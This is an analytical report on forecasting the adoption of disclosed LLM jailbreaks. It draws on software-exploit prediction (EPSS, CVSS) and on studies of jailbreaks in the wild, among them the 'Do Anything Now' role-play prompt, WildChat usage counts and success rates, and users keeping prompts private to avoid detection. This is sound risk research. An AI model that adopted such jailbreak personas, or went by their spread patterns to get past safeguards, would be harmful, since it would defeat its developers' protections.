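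The percentages in the table apply only to flaws that attackers eventually exploited. To get the chance that attackers will use a newly disclosed flaw within *t* days, one has to multiply the base rate *p* by *F*(*t*), the share of exploited flaws that attackers reach in that time. With the 1.3% base rate for machine-found flaws and CrowdSec's 36%, the chance of an attack within a day is about 0.5%. If *t* days pass without an attack, the chance that one will still come is

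*p*(1 − *F*(*t*)) / (1 − *pF*(*t*))

Flaws with public exploit code have a 20% base rate of exploitation. A month with no observed attacks lowers that chance to 13% using VulnCheck's timing data, or to 3.6% using CrowdSec's. CrowdSec's timing is probably the better match for a jailbreak of a public chatbot, since anyone can reach the chatbot over the internet. But the chance should be lowered only if the developer would have noticed an attack.

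### Whether published exploit code causes attacks

Flaws with public code were exploited at roughly seven times the rate of other flaws, and the first report by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute found that detections jumped fivefold when the code came out. But only about half of the exploited flaws in the 2009 to 2018 data of Jacobs and colleagues had public code. Attackers often manage without it, so publishing code doesn't necessarily multiply attacks.

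Attackers and researchers may just be interested in the same flaws. In an invented set of 1,000 flaws, 100 are attractive, and attackers exploit 50 of those and none of the others, whether or not anybody has published code. Researchers publish code for half of the attractive flaws, including 25 of the exploited ones, and for 72 of the other 900. Attackers therefore exploit 25 of the 122 flaws with public code, or 20%, and 25 of the 878 without, or 2.8%. As in the real data, half of the exploited flaws have public code and the first rate is about seven times the second, even though publishing code has no effect on exploitation in this example.

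The fivefold jump is better evidence for a causal effect because it depends on when the code appeared. But published code also helps security companies write rules that recognise the attack, so part of the jump may come from better detection.

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, set out a simple model of an attacker's decision. The attacker pays a fixed cost *C* to write or obtain an exploit and a further cost *c* for each attack, and can launch up to *κ* attacks. A share *n* of systems has the flaw, the owners of a share *θ* have patched it, and each success is worth *ρ*. Attacking is then worthwhile if

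*C* < *κ*(*ρn*(1 − *θ*) − *c*)

Disclosure increases the number of attackers who know about the flaw, exploit code lowers *C*, and patching raises *θ*. Releasing a patch can increase or reduce attacks, because attackers study it while owners install it. For a jailbreak whose full wording is public, *C* is close to zero, and use depends on whether the output is worth the trouble of each attempt.

To test these effects, the researchers used 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers with no legitimate users. They examined the honeypots' traffic for nine periods of about a week each in 2002 and 2003. Attackers targeted 44 of the 328 flaws in the sample. In a simple comparison, publishing a flaw added 0.74 attacks per computer per day, and patching a flaw that was already public removed 0.48.

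Those two averages appear to contain a sign error. Average attacks on published but unpatched flaws fell from 2.24 to 0.28 a day between the third and fourth periods, but the paper records this as a rise of 1.96. Correcting the sign reduces the effect of publication to about 0.25 attacks a day and the effect of patching to almost nothing. A separate regression, which adjusts for lasting differences between flaws, also shows a small increase of 0.11 attacks a day after publication, and one of 0.17 when a patch comes out. The study is therefore modest evidence that publication increases attacks, and weak evidence about patches.

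Arora and colleagues found no significant effect of exploit code, but we can learn very little from this result. Their model gave nearly every attacked flaw its own adjustment, so the estimate for exploit code depended on a single flaw.

A later study with more evidence, Mitra and Ransbotham's (2015) *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared flaws that their finders disclosed to everyone at once (full disclosure) with flaws disclosed through more limited channels. Full disclosure raised the risk of a first attack after the report, and attacks spread faster and reached more of the potential targets, but the total volume of attacks was no higher. According to a Temple University course summary of the study, full disclosure shortens a flaw's effective life and makes activity more intense during that time.

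The comparison is between two ways of publishing, so it can't show what would have happened if the flaws had stayed secret. There is also some evidence that the channel affects the number of attacks. In *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?*, Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey (2008) studied programmes that pay researchers for flaws, and found that flaws disclosed this way were exploited later and had fewer attack alerts. Together, the studies are better evidence that open publication brings attacks forward than that it creates many new ones. They give a reason to expect earlier use of a jailbreak if its wording is public, but not to multiply the probability of adoption by seven.

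An older case suggests that a flaw may not be widely exploited early on, even if it is easy to exploit. In *Windows of Vulnerability*, Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh (2000) studied reports made to CERT/CC about a flaw in phf, a directory program that came with common web servers. An attacker only had to request a suitable web address, so the exploit, like a jailbreak, needed no special program. Jennifer Myers published the details in February 1996, and the first known script to automate the attack appeared in June, but reported intrusions did not rise substantially until August.

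The script could only download a password file, and most of the reported intrusions involved exactly that. The flaw allowed far more, but most of the intruders had apparently used the script without working out what else they could do. Arbaugh and colleagues conclude that automation, more than disclosure, sets off widespread intrusion. They based this on the three flaws with the most reported incidents, so it may not hold for ordinary flaws. Still, it suggests that a jailbreak could be available in a technical paper for months and spread only after somebody turns it into something people can copy and paste.

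### Bursts after the first attack

Once attackers start using a flaw, they use it intermittently. Empirical Security's *Known (Re-)Exploited Vulnerabilities (series 1 of 5)* covers nearly 17,000 CVEs that had already been exploited. On a given day after the first attack, the chance of seeing activity was 32.3% for the next day, 52% for the next seven days and 65.1% for the next thirty.

If every flaw had the same independent 32.3% chance of activity each day, the chance for a week would be

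1 − (1 − 0.323)⁷ ≈ 93%

and the chance for a month would be practically 100%. The real figures are much lower because attacks come in bursts and because flaws differ, with some under attack almost every day and others left alone for long periods.

The date of the last attack helps show whether exploitation has paused or ended. Empirical Security's *Known Exploited vs Recently Exploited* finds that attacks become less likely to resume the longer a flaw has been quiet. A flat 65% forecast of attacks in the next month is too low for a flaw that attackers used recently and far too high for one that has been quiet for more than three weeks.

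Even as an average, 65% may be too high. Empirical Security checks the flat 65% forecast with a Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if activity returned and 0 if it didn't. If activity returned 65% of the time, the forecast should score 0.65 × 0.35, or about 0.23. The reported score is 0.387, which would fit a return rate of about 12%. Either the score is wrong or the second analysis included far more days from flaws that had long been quiet than the first did.

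A few flaws do attract sustained attention. CrowdSec recorded attacks on React2Shell, a flaw published in December 2025, from 887 internet addresses in its first four days of data, and activity peaked at 10,674 addresses on the eighth day after publication. From 9 December to the end of May, CrowdSec counted 308,473 addresses, or about 1,800 for each day. From then until early September it counted 145,562, or about 1,500 for each day, so attackers had not lost much interest nine months after publication.

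These counts are of addresses, though, which attackers can change easily. Only 5.3% of the early group still appeared a week later, and 0.2% after twelve weeks, while the campaign continued. An AI company that tracked only the first accounts to use a jailbreak could see the same steep fall and wrongly conclude that use had stopped.

Some late activity is also harmless. Log4Shell, a notorious flaw from 2021, still has the maximum severity score of 10, but CrowdSec gives it 3 out of 10 for current exploitation. Koechlin thinks the people still scanning for it are more likely to be stragglers, security testers and official response teams than serious attackers.

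### Why attacks outlast the patch

A patch protects a computer only after its owner installs it. In all three cases that Arbaugh and colleagues studied, a patch had been available for at least a month before sites reported intrusions to CERT/CC. The researchers had expected intrusions to climb until the vendor released a patch and then decline. Reports of phf intrusions continued until November 1998, more than two and a half years after the fix. Reports for a flaw in BIND, software that translates internet names into numerical addresses, lasted about six months. The researchers attributed this shorter period to more careful maintenance of such important machines.

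These counts depend on victims who noticed an intrusion and chose to report it. People also tire of reporting an old flaw, so the decline may partly reflect their loss of interest. With that caveat, Browne, Arbaugh and colleagues (2000), in *A Trend Analysis of Exploitations*, found that one formula fitted the reports for all three flaws:

*C* = *I* + *S*√*M*

Here *C* is the total number of incidents so far, *M* is the time since exploitation began, and *I* and *S* are constants fitted to each flaw. The rate of new incidents is *S* / (2√*M*), which halves between the first month and the fourth, and halves again by the sixteenth. Under this formula, use has no fixed half-life, so a forecast that assumes one would underestimate late attacks. Three heavily exploited flaws are too few to establish a general law, and incidents could still come in daily bursts even if monthly totals follow a smooth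 curve.

Owners are still slow to install patches. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that the median time to patch in Verizon's annual study of data breaches rose from 32 days to 43. CISA's latest directive, which Garrity discusses, recommends fixing some flaws within three days when there is evidence of exploitation and other signs of high risk.

Some owners have no ready-made patch to install. In October 2026, researchers disclosed PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70% of websites. CrowdSec counted more than 450 attackers in the first 24 hours of observed exploitation. It also estimated that 48% of PHP sites ran versions for which the PHP project had not published a full release containing the fix. Their owners had to build a corrected version themselves, wait for another supplier to provide one, or move to a newer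 version, which can break a site.

Unpatched systems keep old flaws useful to attackers. CrowdSec's 50 most exploited CVEs include flaws from 2002, 2012 and 2013, and 19 come from 2021 and 2022. *On the Internet, Everything Old is Exploitable Again* (Censys, 2025), which uses data from the monitoring firm GreyNoise, reports that flaws more than five years old were among the most frequent targets in 2024. Attackers also sometimes start exploiting a flaw years after it becomes public. Of the flaws that VulnCheck first saw exploited in the first half of 2026, 55 (11%) had been public for at least four years.

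This long tail is a poor guide to jailbreaks of hosted models, because the developer can change the model for all users at once. It is more relevant to models that people download and run themselves, since old copies remain in use until their owners replace them.

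## How exploit prediction works and how well

A Windows flaw with working exploit code online is more likely to attract attackers than a flaw in an obscure plugin, but a base rate gives both the same chance of exploitation. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates a separate probability for each CVE that sensors will record an attempt to exploit it in the next 30 days. FIRST, an international forum of security response teams, hosts the group behind EPSS, and anyone can download the scores for free. A similar system for jailbreaks would let a developer start from a forecast for a particular technique instead of an average across all techniques.

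### How EPSS produces a score

*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) is the fullest public account of the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS). It describes version 3, which was built from two sets of data. One was a record of past attacks from Fortinet, AlienVault, the Shadowserver Foundation and GreyNoise. These organisations run honeypots and intrusion-detection systems, which compare traffic with signatures of known attacks. The record shows whether any of the four detected an attempt to exploit a given CVE on a given day. An attempt counts even if it fails or the target doesn't have the flaw. The record covers July 2016 to December 2022 and contains 6.4 million days of detected activity, counted separately for each of 12,243 CVEs.

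The other set describes the flaws themselves, using 1,477 variables, more than a thousand of which indicate the vendor. The rest include the type of coding error, phrases in the description such as "remote attacker", the CVSS ratings, the flaw's age, and the number of Twitter posts about it in the past 7, 30 and 90 days. Others show whether exploit code is on public sites and whether hacking tools can scan for the flaw. As a group, the exploit-code variables contribute most to the scores. The most influential single variable is the number of references in the CVE entry, probably because people write more about flaws that interest them.

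A method called gradient-boosted trees then estimates how these variables relate to attacks. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a number. The method builds one tree, then another to correct the first one's errors, and so on for 65 rounds. Trees can account for combinations of variables, so exploit code can have a larger effect on the prediction when attackers can also reach the flaw remotely.

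The researchers tested the model on later data, so it couldn't do well by memorising the attacks it was supposed to predict. They trained it on the year to 31 October 2022, skipped November, and calculated scores from what was known on 1 December. They compared these scores with the attacks the sensors recorded up to 30 December.

Scores change daily because many of the variables do, such as when someone posts exploit code, people start discussing the flaw, or the flaw gets older. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Tan and colleagues in which 677 CVEs changed score on an average day, with increases more than three times as common as decreases.

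### Coverage and efficiency

Suppose that attackers exploit 600 of 10,000 CVEs. A rule flags 500 CVEs for urgent patching, and attackers exploit 400 of those. The rule's efficiency, the share of flagged CVEs that attackers exploit, is 400 / 500 = 80%. Its coverage, the share of exploited CVEs that it flags, is 400 / 600 = 67%. Anyone who follows the rule urgently patches 100 CVEs that attackers don't exploit and misses 200 that they do.

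Picking CVEs at random would give an efficiency of about 6%, the base rate, so this rule is 80 / 6 ≈ 13 times as efficient as chance. Dividing coverage by the share of CVEs flagged gives the same answer (67% / 5% ≈ 13), so either calculation can be used if a publication leaves out a figure the other needs. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading, since a rule that flagged nothing would be correct for about 94% of CVEs.

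Lowering the score at which a rule flags a flaw usually raises coverage and reduces efficiency. At the threshold that best balanced the two, version 3 flagged 3.5% of CVEs, with an efficiency of 78.5% and a coverage of 67.8%. To compare models without choosing a threshold, researchers plot efficiency against coverage for every threshold and measure the area under the curve. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores about the base rate.

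### Five versions

The first version was simple enough for a spreadsheet. In *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2019) used 25,159 flaws, of which attackers had exploited 921 within a year of publication. They chose 16 variables and gave each a weight. Adding up the weights that apply to a flaw, along with a constant of −6.18, gives its log-odds, and then

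probability of exploitation within 12 months = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−log-odds))

A flaw with none of the listed attributes has a 0.2% probability of exploitation. BlueKeep, a flaw in Microsoft's remote desktop feature, gets 2.44 points because the vendor is Microsoft, 2.00 for an exploit in a ready-made attack toolkit, 1.50 for published exploit code, 2.42 for its ten references, 0.57 because it lets attackers run code and 0.23 because they can do so remotely. Adding these points to the baseline log-odds gives 2.98, which is a probability of 95%.

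Without the two exploit-code terms, the predicted probability would fall from 95% to 37%. Jacobs and colleagues present such what-if calculations as a strength of the model, but its weights reflect only correlations, so the drop doesn't measure how publishing the code affected the chance of exploitation.

Version 2 of EPSS shortened the forecast from 12 months to 30 days because users decide what to patch month by month and found the longer forecast impractical. It also replaced the spreadsheet formula with boosted trees. According to Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, version 4 added detections of malware and of attacks on individual machines, bringing the number of CVEs with recorded activity to about 12,000 a month. Empirical Security provides the training and infrastructure for EPSS and sells support for it.

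| Version | Year | Main changes | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2019 | 16 variables, 12-month forecast | 0.300 (December 2022 test) |
| 2 | 2022 | Boosted trees, 1,164 variables, 30-day forecast | 0.429 (same test) |
| 3 | 2023 | 1,477 variables, more sources of attack data | 0.779 (same test) |
| 4 | 2025 | Malware and endpoint detections | 0.514 (May 2026 test) |
| 5 | 2026 | Better recognition of exploit code, new calibration | 0.633 (same May 2026 test) |

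The last two results come from Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, which advertises version 5 as a 23% improvement, based on a rise from 0.514 to 0.633 on data for 4 May 2026. The announcement doesn't name the measure, but it is probably the area under the curve, since a perfect model would score 1 and a random guess about 0.025. A 23% higher score doesn't mean that version 5 catches 23% more exploited flaws.

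The company that maintains the model made the comparison, which covers a single date. Version 4 was over a year old by then, and version 3 had lost a little accuracy in its two years of use, so some of the gain may come from fresher training data. The drop from version 3's 0.779 isn't evidence that EPSS got worse, because the attack data had changed and the score for random guessing had fallen from about 4% to 2.5%, which makes a high score harder to reach.

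### How CVSS compares

Many organisations still decide what to patch with CVSS, the severity score, often by fixing everything rated 7 or higher. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 1* found that flagging flaws rated 8 or more was no more efficient than chance, where efficiency is the share of flagged flaws that count as successes. The study seems to have counted a flaw as a success if it had published exploit code, as 23% did, so this is probably not a finding about attacks, though people often repeat it as one. Attackers had exploited only 2% of the study's 94,597 flaws, yet it gives the CVSS 7 rule an efficiency of 32%. If only exploited flaws counted as successes, a rule with that efficiency could flag at most about 6% of the list, and CVSS 7 flags far more.

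The 2019 EPSS paper gives CVSS a slightly better result for predicting attacks themselves. Of the 6,550 flaws in the test, 1,652 had a CVSS score of 8 or more, and attackers exploited 135 of those, an efficiency of 8.2% compared with a base rate of 4.2%. The table shows this result beside later ones. Some of the efficiencies are calculated from the other columns.

| Rule | Test | CVEs flagged | Efficiency | Coverage | Times better than chance |
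|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 8 or more | 2019 paper | 25% | 8.2% | 49% | 1.9 |
| EPSS version 1, same coverage | 2019 paper | 11% | 18% | 49% | 4.3 |
| CVSS 7 or more | December 2022 | 58% | 6% | 82% | 1.4 |
| EPSS version 3, 0.088 or more | December 2022 | 7.3% | 46% | 82% | 11 |
| CISA's known-exploited list | December 2022 | 0.5% | 53% | 5.9% | 13 |
| Exploit in Metasploit | December 2022 | 1.0% | 60.5% | 14.9% | 15 |
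| CVSS 7 or more | Version 4 release | 51% | 6% | 75% | 1.5 |
| EPSS version 4, same coverage | Version 4 release | 6% | 47% | 75% | 12 |

CVSS scores carry a little information about attacks. Choosing which flaws to patch by CVSS score meant patching about 110,000 of them, while EPSS version 3 achieved the same coverage with under 14,000. The CVSS base score isn't meant to measure overall risk, according to its specification.

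The simple rule of flagging every vulnerability with an exploit in Metasploit, a toolkit of ready-made exploits, also did well, beating CISA's list on both measures. Part of that advantage may again come from better detection of attacks whose code is public. CISA's list had low coverage because it contained only 866 CVEs, while the sensors recorded activity against almost 8,000 that month.

If EPSS scores are probabilities and not just a ranking, about 10% of the flaws scored at 10% should see exploitation activity. Forecasts closely matched outcomes in the December 2022 test. Jacobs and colleagues also report a Brier score of 0.0162, which they call objectively very low. But because exploitation is rare, a forecast of 4% for every CVE would have scored about 0.04. EPSS reduced that error by about 60%, which is good but less striking than the raw score.

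### From 30 days to a year

The earlier formula for a group of flaws can also extend a 30-day score over a longer period, with successive time windows in place of flaws. With a 1% chance in each of 12 independent windows, the chance of at least one attack is

1 − (1 − 0.01)¹² ≈ 11%

Hellsten and colleagues made this calculation for 113 flaws in a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power network that hackers attacked in 2015. Assuming that each score stayed constant for a year raised the median from 3% to 35%. They rightly call this assumption naive.

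A flaw attacked in one month is more likely to be attacked in the next, so 30-day scores alone don't show how many flaws will be exploited over a year. Suppose 1,000 flaws each have a 30-day score of 1%, and attackers exploit ten of them every month. If they pick ten new flaws each time, they will have used 120 by the end of the year, or 12%. If they keep using the same ten, the total is only ten, or 1%. The 30-day scores are equally accurate in both cases.

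Attackers mostly return to the same flaws. Almost 8,000 CVEs, about 4% of the list, had exploitation activity in December 2022. If attackers picked a new 4% at random every month, they would reach about 40% of all CVEs within a year. But the sensors had recorded activity against only 6.4% in six and a half years. Some of this gap reflects lasting differences between flaws, which individual EPSS scores partly capture, but the gap still shows that the simple formula can be badly wrong.

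The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has proposed a metric that depends on this formula. Mell and Spring (2025), in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, estimate the chance that a flaw has already been exploited, which they call LEV, by combining its past EPSS scores:

LEV = 1 − (1 − *e*₁)(1 − *e*₂)(1 − *e*₃)…

Here *e*₁, *e*₂ and so on are the scores at the start of successive 30-day windows, with the last one scaled down if its window is incomplete. One of their examples is a flaw in SupportCandy, a WordPress plugin. Its score began at zero, peaked at 0.16 and then hovered around 0.05. Over 20 windows, these small chances combine to give an LEV of 70%.

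Mell and Spring present LEV as a lower bound. They argue that past exploitation makes future exploitation more likely, since it shows that the flaw is useful, that attackers can reach it and that sensors can detect the attack. Attackers also have little reason to abandon a tool that works. EPSS doesn't use its sensor record of earlier attacks on a flaw as an input, so its score is too low for a flaw already under attack. (Version 3 does use CISA's list as an input, so it isn't completely blind to past attacks.)

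All of this seems right, but it suggests that LEV would tend to overestimate, rather than underestimate, the chance that a flaw has been attacked. Each factor in the formula should be the chance of no attack in a window *given that there was none before*. If EPSS scores are correct on average but too low for flaws with past attacks, they must be too high for flaws without any. Mell and Spring list a false assumption of independence as a possible source of error, and they say that nobody can yet measure the margin of error because the necessary attack data aren't public.

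Mell and Spring's own totals suggest that the error can be large. LEV implies that attackers have exploited 1.5% of CVEs published since March 2023, all with version 3 scores. For all CVEs it implies 14.6%, more than twice the share in the sensor data. Subtracting one of their totals from another gives 29% for CVEs published between April 2021 and February 2022, when version 1 was in use. They attribute the excess to the lower accuracy of older scores. A likelier cause is that version 1 forecast exploitation over a full year, so combining its scores every 30 days counts much the same risk repeatedly.

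If a new jailbreak has a steady 1% chance of being used each month, 11% is therefore closer to an upper limit on its chance of being used within a year than to a best estimate.

### How far to trust the scores

CERT/CC (2022) criticised version 2 because only a handful of people could see its code and data, even within the group that oversees EPSS. Donors could also withdraw the data at any time. The developers now have more data partners, but the security companies still keep their attack records private. The developers publish every score, so outsiders can check the forecasts without knowing how the model works, but only if they have attack records of their own. NIST is still looking for partners that have them.

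A more basic problem is that the model can learn only from attacks that sensors recognise. CERT/CC estimated that about 10% of CVEs had an intrusion-detection signature, so exploitation of the other 90% could not be recorded. Since 6.4% of CVEs had recorded activity, attackers would have tried well over half of the flaws with signatures. We can't assume the same rate for the rest, because companies write signatures for the flaws they expect attackers to use. Jacobs and colleagues reply that their data are plausibly representative of mass exploitation, but concede that the data are weaker on medical devices, industrial equipment and attacks that don't cross a network. Their reply is a fair defence of EPSS as a forecast of mass attacks on ordinary office systems.

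The most important objection for a new jailbreak is that scores may rise only after attacks begin. An attack can itself lead to references, online discussion and a place on CISA's list. The published tests don't settle this, because most of the exploitation in them is of CVEs that had already been attacked. Across the 12,243 CVEs with any activity, there were about 157 first attacks a month on average, equal to 2% of the nearly 8,000 CVEs active in December 2022. A model could miss all of these first attacks and still have excellent coverage.

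Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025) studied this early period in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*. For each of the 1,226 CVEs on CISA's list, they found the highest monthly EPSS score before CISA added it. Only 19.9% had reached 0.5, and 22.4% had no score. Excluding the unscored CVEs raises the first figure to only about 26%.

A threshold of 0.5 is a harsh test, since a low score isn't a prediction of safety. If 50,000 flaws each have a 1% chance of being exploited, attackers should exploit about 500 of them, and none will have had a high score. CISA's list also includes attacks that EPSS's sensors can't detect. But the result still means that EPSS seldom gives a confident warning before a flaw's exploitation becomes widely known. Version 3's coverage of 67.8% isn't the chance of foreseeing a first attack.

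Scoring systems also rank flaws differently. Koscinski and colleagues applied four of them to 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed in 2024, and only five flaws appeared in the top 100 of all four. CVSS rated 12 of the 13 exploited flaws at 7 or above, but it also rated more than half of all 600 that high. Much of the disagreement arises because the systems measure different things, such as severity, urgency or likelihood. Hellsten and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.77 between EPSS and IronMiner, a private Lockheed Martin score that is also meant to reflect exploitation, and only moderate correlations between either of them and CVSS. Three of the paper's six authors work for Lockheed Martin, and the two scores use some of the same public information, so their agreement doesn't prove that they are accurate. But their weaker correlations with CVSS suggest that a severity rating, for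 a flaw or a jailbreak, is a poor substitute for a forecast of use.

### What a jailbreak version would need

EPSS depends first on stable identifiers. Its developers could combine records from rival companies because all of them used CVE numbers. In 2019 they left out flaws without a CVE number because the sources shared no other identifier. Jailbreaks have no equivalent beyond a few CERT/CC notes. Issuing numbers wouldn't be enough, because people can reword a jailbreak, and somebody would have to decide when two prompts use the same technique. Tracking families of jailbreaks would be easier but would leave fewer items to learn from.

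A prediction model also has to be trained on vulnerabilities or jailbreaks that nobody used, which requires a full list of disclosures. The CVE list is close to complete for software. No such list exists for jailbreaks, and the ones that become public tend to be those that interested journalists or researchers. A model trained on famous jailbreaks would overestimate how often people adopt ordinary ones.

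Jailbreaks come closest to having the third ingredient, records of use from many sites. The developer of a hosted model can in principle search every conversation on its service, while Fortinet's sensors cover only its customers' networks. But each developer has records only for its own service, and no public project pools them as EPSS pools sensor data. Someone would also have to write the equivalent of a signature for each jailbreak. Without one, a widely used jailbreak would look unused, like an exploited CVE that no sensor can recognise.

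Finally, a prediction model needs enough cases of adoption. The 2019 model had 921 exploited flaws for 16 variables, or about 58 for each. A common rule of thumb is at least ten per variable, so even a model with three variables would need about 30 adopted jailbreaks. Getting that many would take 500 disclosed jailbreaks with known outcomes at the 6% rate from sensor data, or about 2,300 at the 1.3% rate for machine-found flaws. 0DIN's 130 working jailbreaks against Opus 4.7 would yield about eight adoptions at the 6% rate, even if all were public and somebody tracked every one.

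## What records of real use show about jailbreaks

EPSS is trained on records of attacks. The closest public equivalents for jailbreaks are collections of prompts that people share online, logs from free chatbots whose users agreed to have their chats published, and AI companies' reports of the misuse they detect. Most of the detailed counts come from 2023, when safeguards were weaker, so they are better evidence about how people find and copy jailbreaks than about how often jailbreaks work today.

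### How jailbreaks spread online

For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023, roughly ChatGPT's first year. The prompts came from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. The researchers classed 1,405 of them as jailbreaks, mostly because users had tagged them that way. Three people then independently labelled a sample of 400 prompts and almost always agreed.

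To choose the Discord servers, the researchers searched a public directory for "ChatGPT", looked at the 20 results with the most members, and kept those with channels for collecting prompts. The collection therefore favours large, easy-to-find communities. It also uses a broad definition of a jailbreak. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, went through 2,674 jailbreak entries in the released data and kept only about 900 as universal jailbreaks. Many of the rest were long role-play stories written to get explicit content. A developer that worries only about universal jailbreaks should therefore reduce the counts by about two-thirds. (The released data has more entries than the study has jailbreaks, presumably because some prompts appear in several places.)

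Many of the prompts were variants of one another. Shen and colleagues compared every pair by the number of single-character edits needed to turn one prompt into the other. They linked pairs with a similarity score above 0.5, then used a clustering algorithm to group closely linked prompts into 131 families. Since this method compares wording, it would put a translation or a thorough rewrite of a jailbreak in a different family from the original.

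About 91% of the families had fewer than nine prompts. On average, two accounts shared such a family on two sources over 42 days. For the 11 larger families that the researchers examined, the averages were 24 accounts, seven sources and 208 days. If a family counts as adopted once it has nine prompts, 11 of 131 were adopted, or 8.4%. This is a poor substitute for a base rate because it counts people who posted a prompt, not people who used one. It also leaves out jailbreaks that nobody posted in these communities, including any that appeared only in research papers. The figures do support the same uneven pattern of spread as in software.

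The difference in lifespan is harder to interpret, because a family with more prompts will usually cover a longer period even if people lose interest in it at the same rate. But two prompts posted on random dates in the same year would be four months apart on average. The small families lasted only 42 days, so they probably died out quickly, unless many of them contained just one prompt. The 208-day average for the large families is likely too low, because three of the 11 were still appearing when the collection ended in December 2023.

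Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 632 did so only once. Another 28 shared them over more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each. The most active account posted 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers over 250 days, and quickly adapted its GPT-3.5 prompts to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard. Software attackers similarly include a few people who write exploits and many who run them.

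Jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the prompt-sharing websites an average of 23 days later. This lag is roughly the time a jailbreak took to reach people outside the communities that developed it. It isn't the delay before first use, since anyone on the Discord server could paste in a prompt the day it appeared. The figure is also dated, because from September 2023 websites supplied more than three-quarters of the jailbreaks in the collection. Two of the large families appeared only on the website FlowGPT, so they had no lag.

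One family took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Shen and colleagues found comments on Discord in which users explicitly asked one another not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. With so few large families, one delay this long could raise the average considerably. The delay also means that people can use a jailbreak for months before it first appears in public, as with a zero-day attack on software. A developer that watches only public websites would date the start of such a jailbreak's spread too late.

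### Copies of shared prompts in chat logs

In *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) recorded how people used a chatbot, including their attempts to jailbreak it. From April 2023 to May 2024, they offered free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a public website. Users didn't need an account but had to agree to have their conversations published. The dataset has 1,039,785 conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses.

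Many of the jailbreak prompts in WildChat, a dataset of real ChatGPT conversations, were exact copies of prompts circulating online, which is direct evidence that people adopt published jailbreaks. Zhao and colleagues counted 9,845 occurrences of the seven most prominent ones. "Do Anything Now", an early jailbreak that has the model play a character without rules, came from the most IP addresses, 531, and occurred 2,337 times. A prompt for erotic writing, to judge by its name, occurred 3,903 times but came from 211 addresses. The least used of the seven came from 45.

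At most 0.6% of all addresses used any of the seven prompts, and the share is lower if some addresses used more than one. The prompts averaged 185 addresses each and 7.6 occurrences per address, which roughly correspond to *n* and *c* in the earlier formula for the share of conversations. Both figures are high for an ordinary adopted jailbreak, because Zhao and colleagues picked the seven for their prominence. Estimating *p*, the probability of adoption, would also require a count of the published jailbreaks that nobody tried.

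The counts suggest that many people try a famous jailbreak but don't keep using it. "Do Anything Now" had by far the most users, but they used it only 4.4 times each, compared with 18.5 times for the erotic prompt. It also had the lowest success rate, 16%, while the other six ranged from 38% to 71%. But Zhao and colleagues counted a success whenever either of two automatic classifiers flagged the reply as toxic. Erotica is much more likely to be flagged than calmly worded dangerous instructions, so the differences in success rate may reflect what people asked for as much as which jailbreak worked.

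One of the seven prompts shares its distinctive name with a keyword of the prompt family that Discord users tried to keep private. It occurred 356 times from 72 addresses, so its users probably outnumbered the 22 accounts that had shared prompts from that family. The table of counts has no dates for individual prompts, so it is unclear whether this use came before or after the family became public.

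WildChat's users were not typical. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared a later, larger version of the dataset with conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. They found that WildChat overrepresents heavy users and contains a large amount of traffic that looks like software repeatedly sending the same template. The heaviest template traffic came after August 2024, too late to affect the counts by Zhao and colleagues. The excess of heavy users does matter for those counts, because 211 addresses produced 40% of the recorded uses of the top seven jailbreaks.

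The site's design probably raised the jailbreak rate further, since people without accounts don't risk losing one. But someone planning a serious crime would have good reason to avoid a service that publishes its conversations. WildChat therefore likely overstates jailbreaking for entertainment and understates jailbreaking for crime.

Piet and colleagues got a lower count with a different method. They needed to remove jailbreaks from a set of WildChat prompts so they could use the rest as examples of harmless use. They sent the prompts to Mistral, a small open model, and used OpenAI's moderation classifier to flag toxic replies. They then read the 1,200 prompts that had produced those replies and found 54 jailbreaks. They kept 19,650 prompts as benign, so jailbreaks made up 0.27% of the combined total. This method would miss a jailbreak that failed on Mistral or one tested with a harmless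 question.

### Why 5% is not a jailbreak rate

A much larger analysis seems to give a far higher rate. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, combined six datasets totalling 2,224,629 conversations. They labelled 36,288 as successful jailbreaks and 73,941 as unsuccessful ones. Together these make up 5.0% of all the conversations, a figure that could be mistaken for the share in which people attempt a jailbreak.

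The labels come from toxicity scores, which range from 0 to 1. Creo and colleagues counted a conversation as a jailbreak if the user's side scored at least 0.5, and counted the jailbreak as successful if the model's side did too. Someone who swears at a chatbot over a wrong recipe can therefore be counted as attempting a jailbreak, while someone who politely uses a real jailbreak to ask about poisons can be counted as normal. Creo and colleagues looked at outcomes because intent is hard to measure in data like this. That is a reasonable way to study toxic conversations, but it makes the 5% unsuitable as an estimate of jailbreak use.

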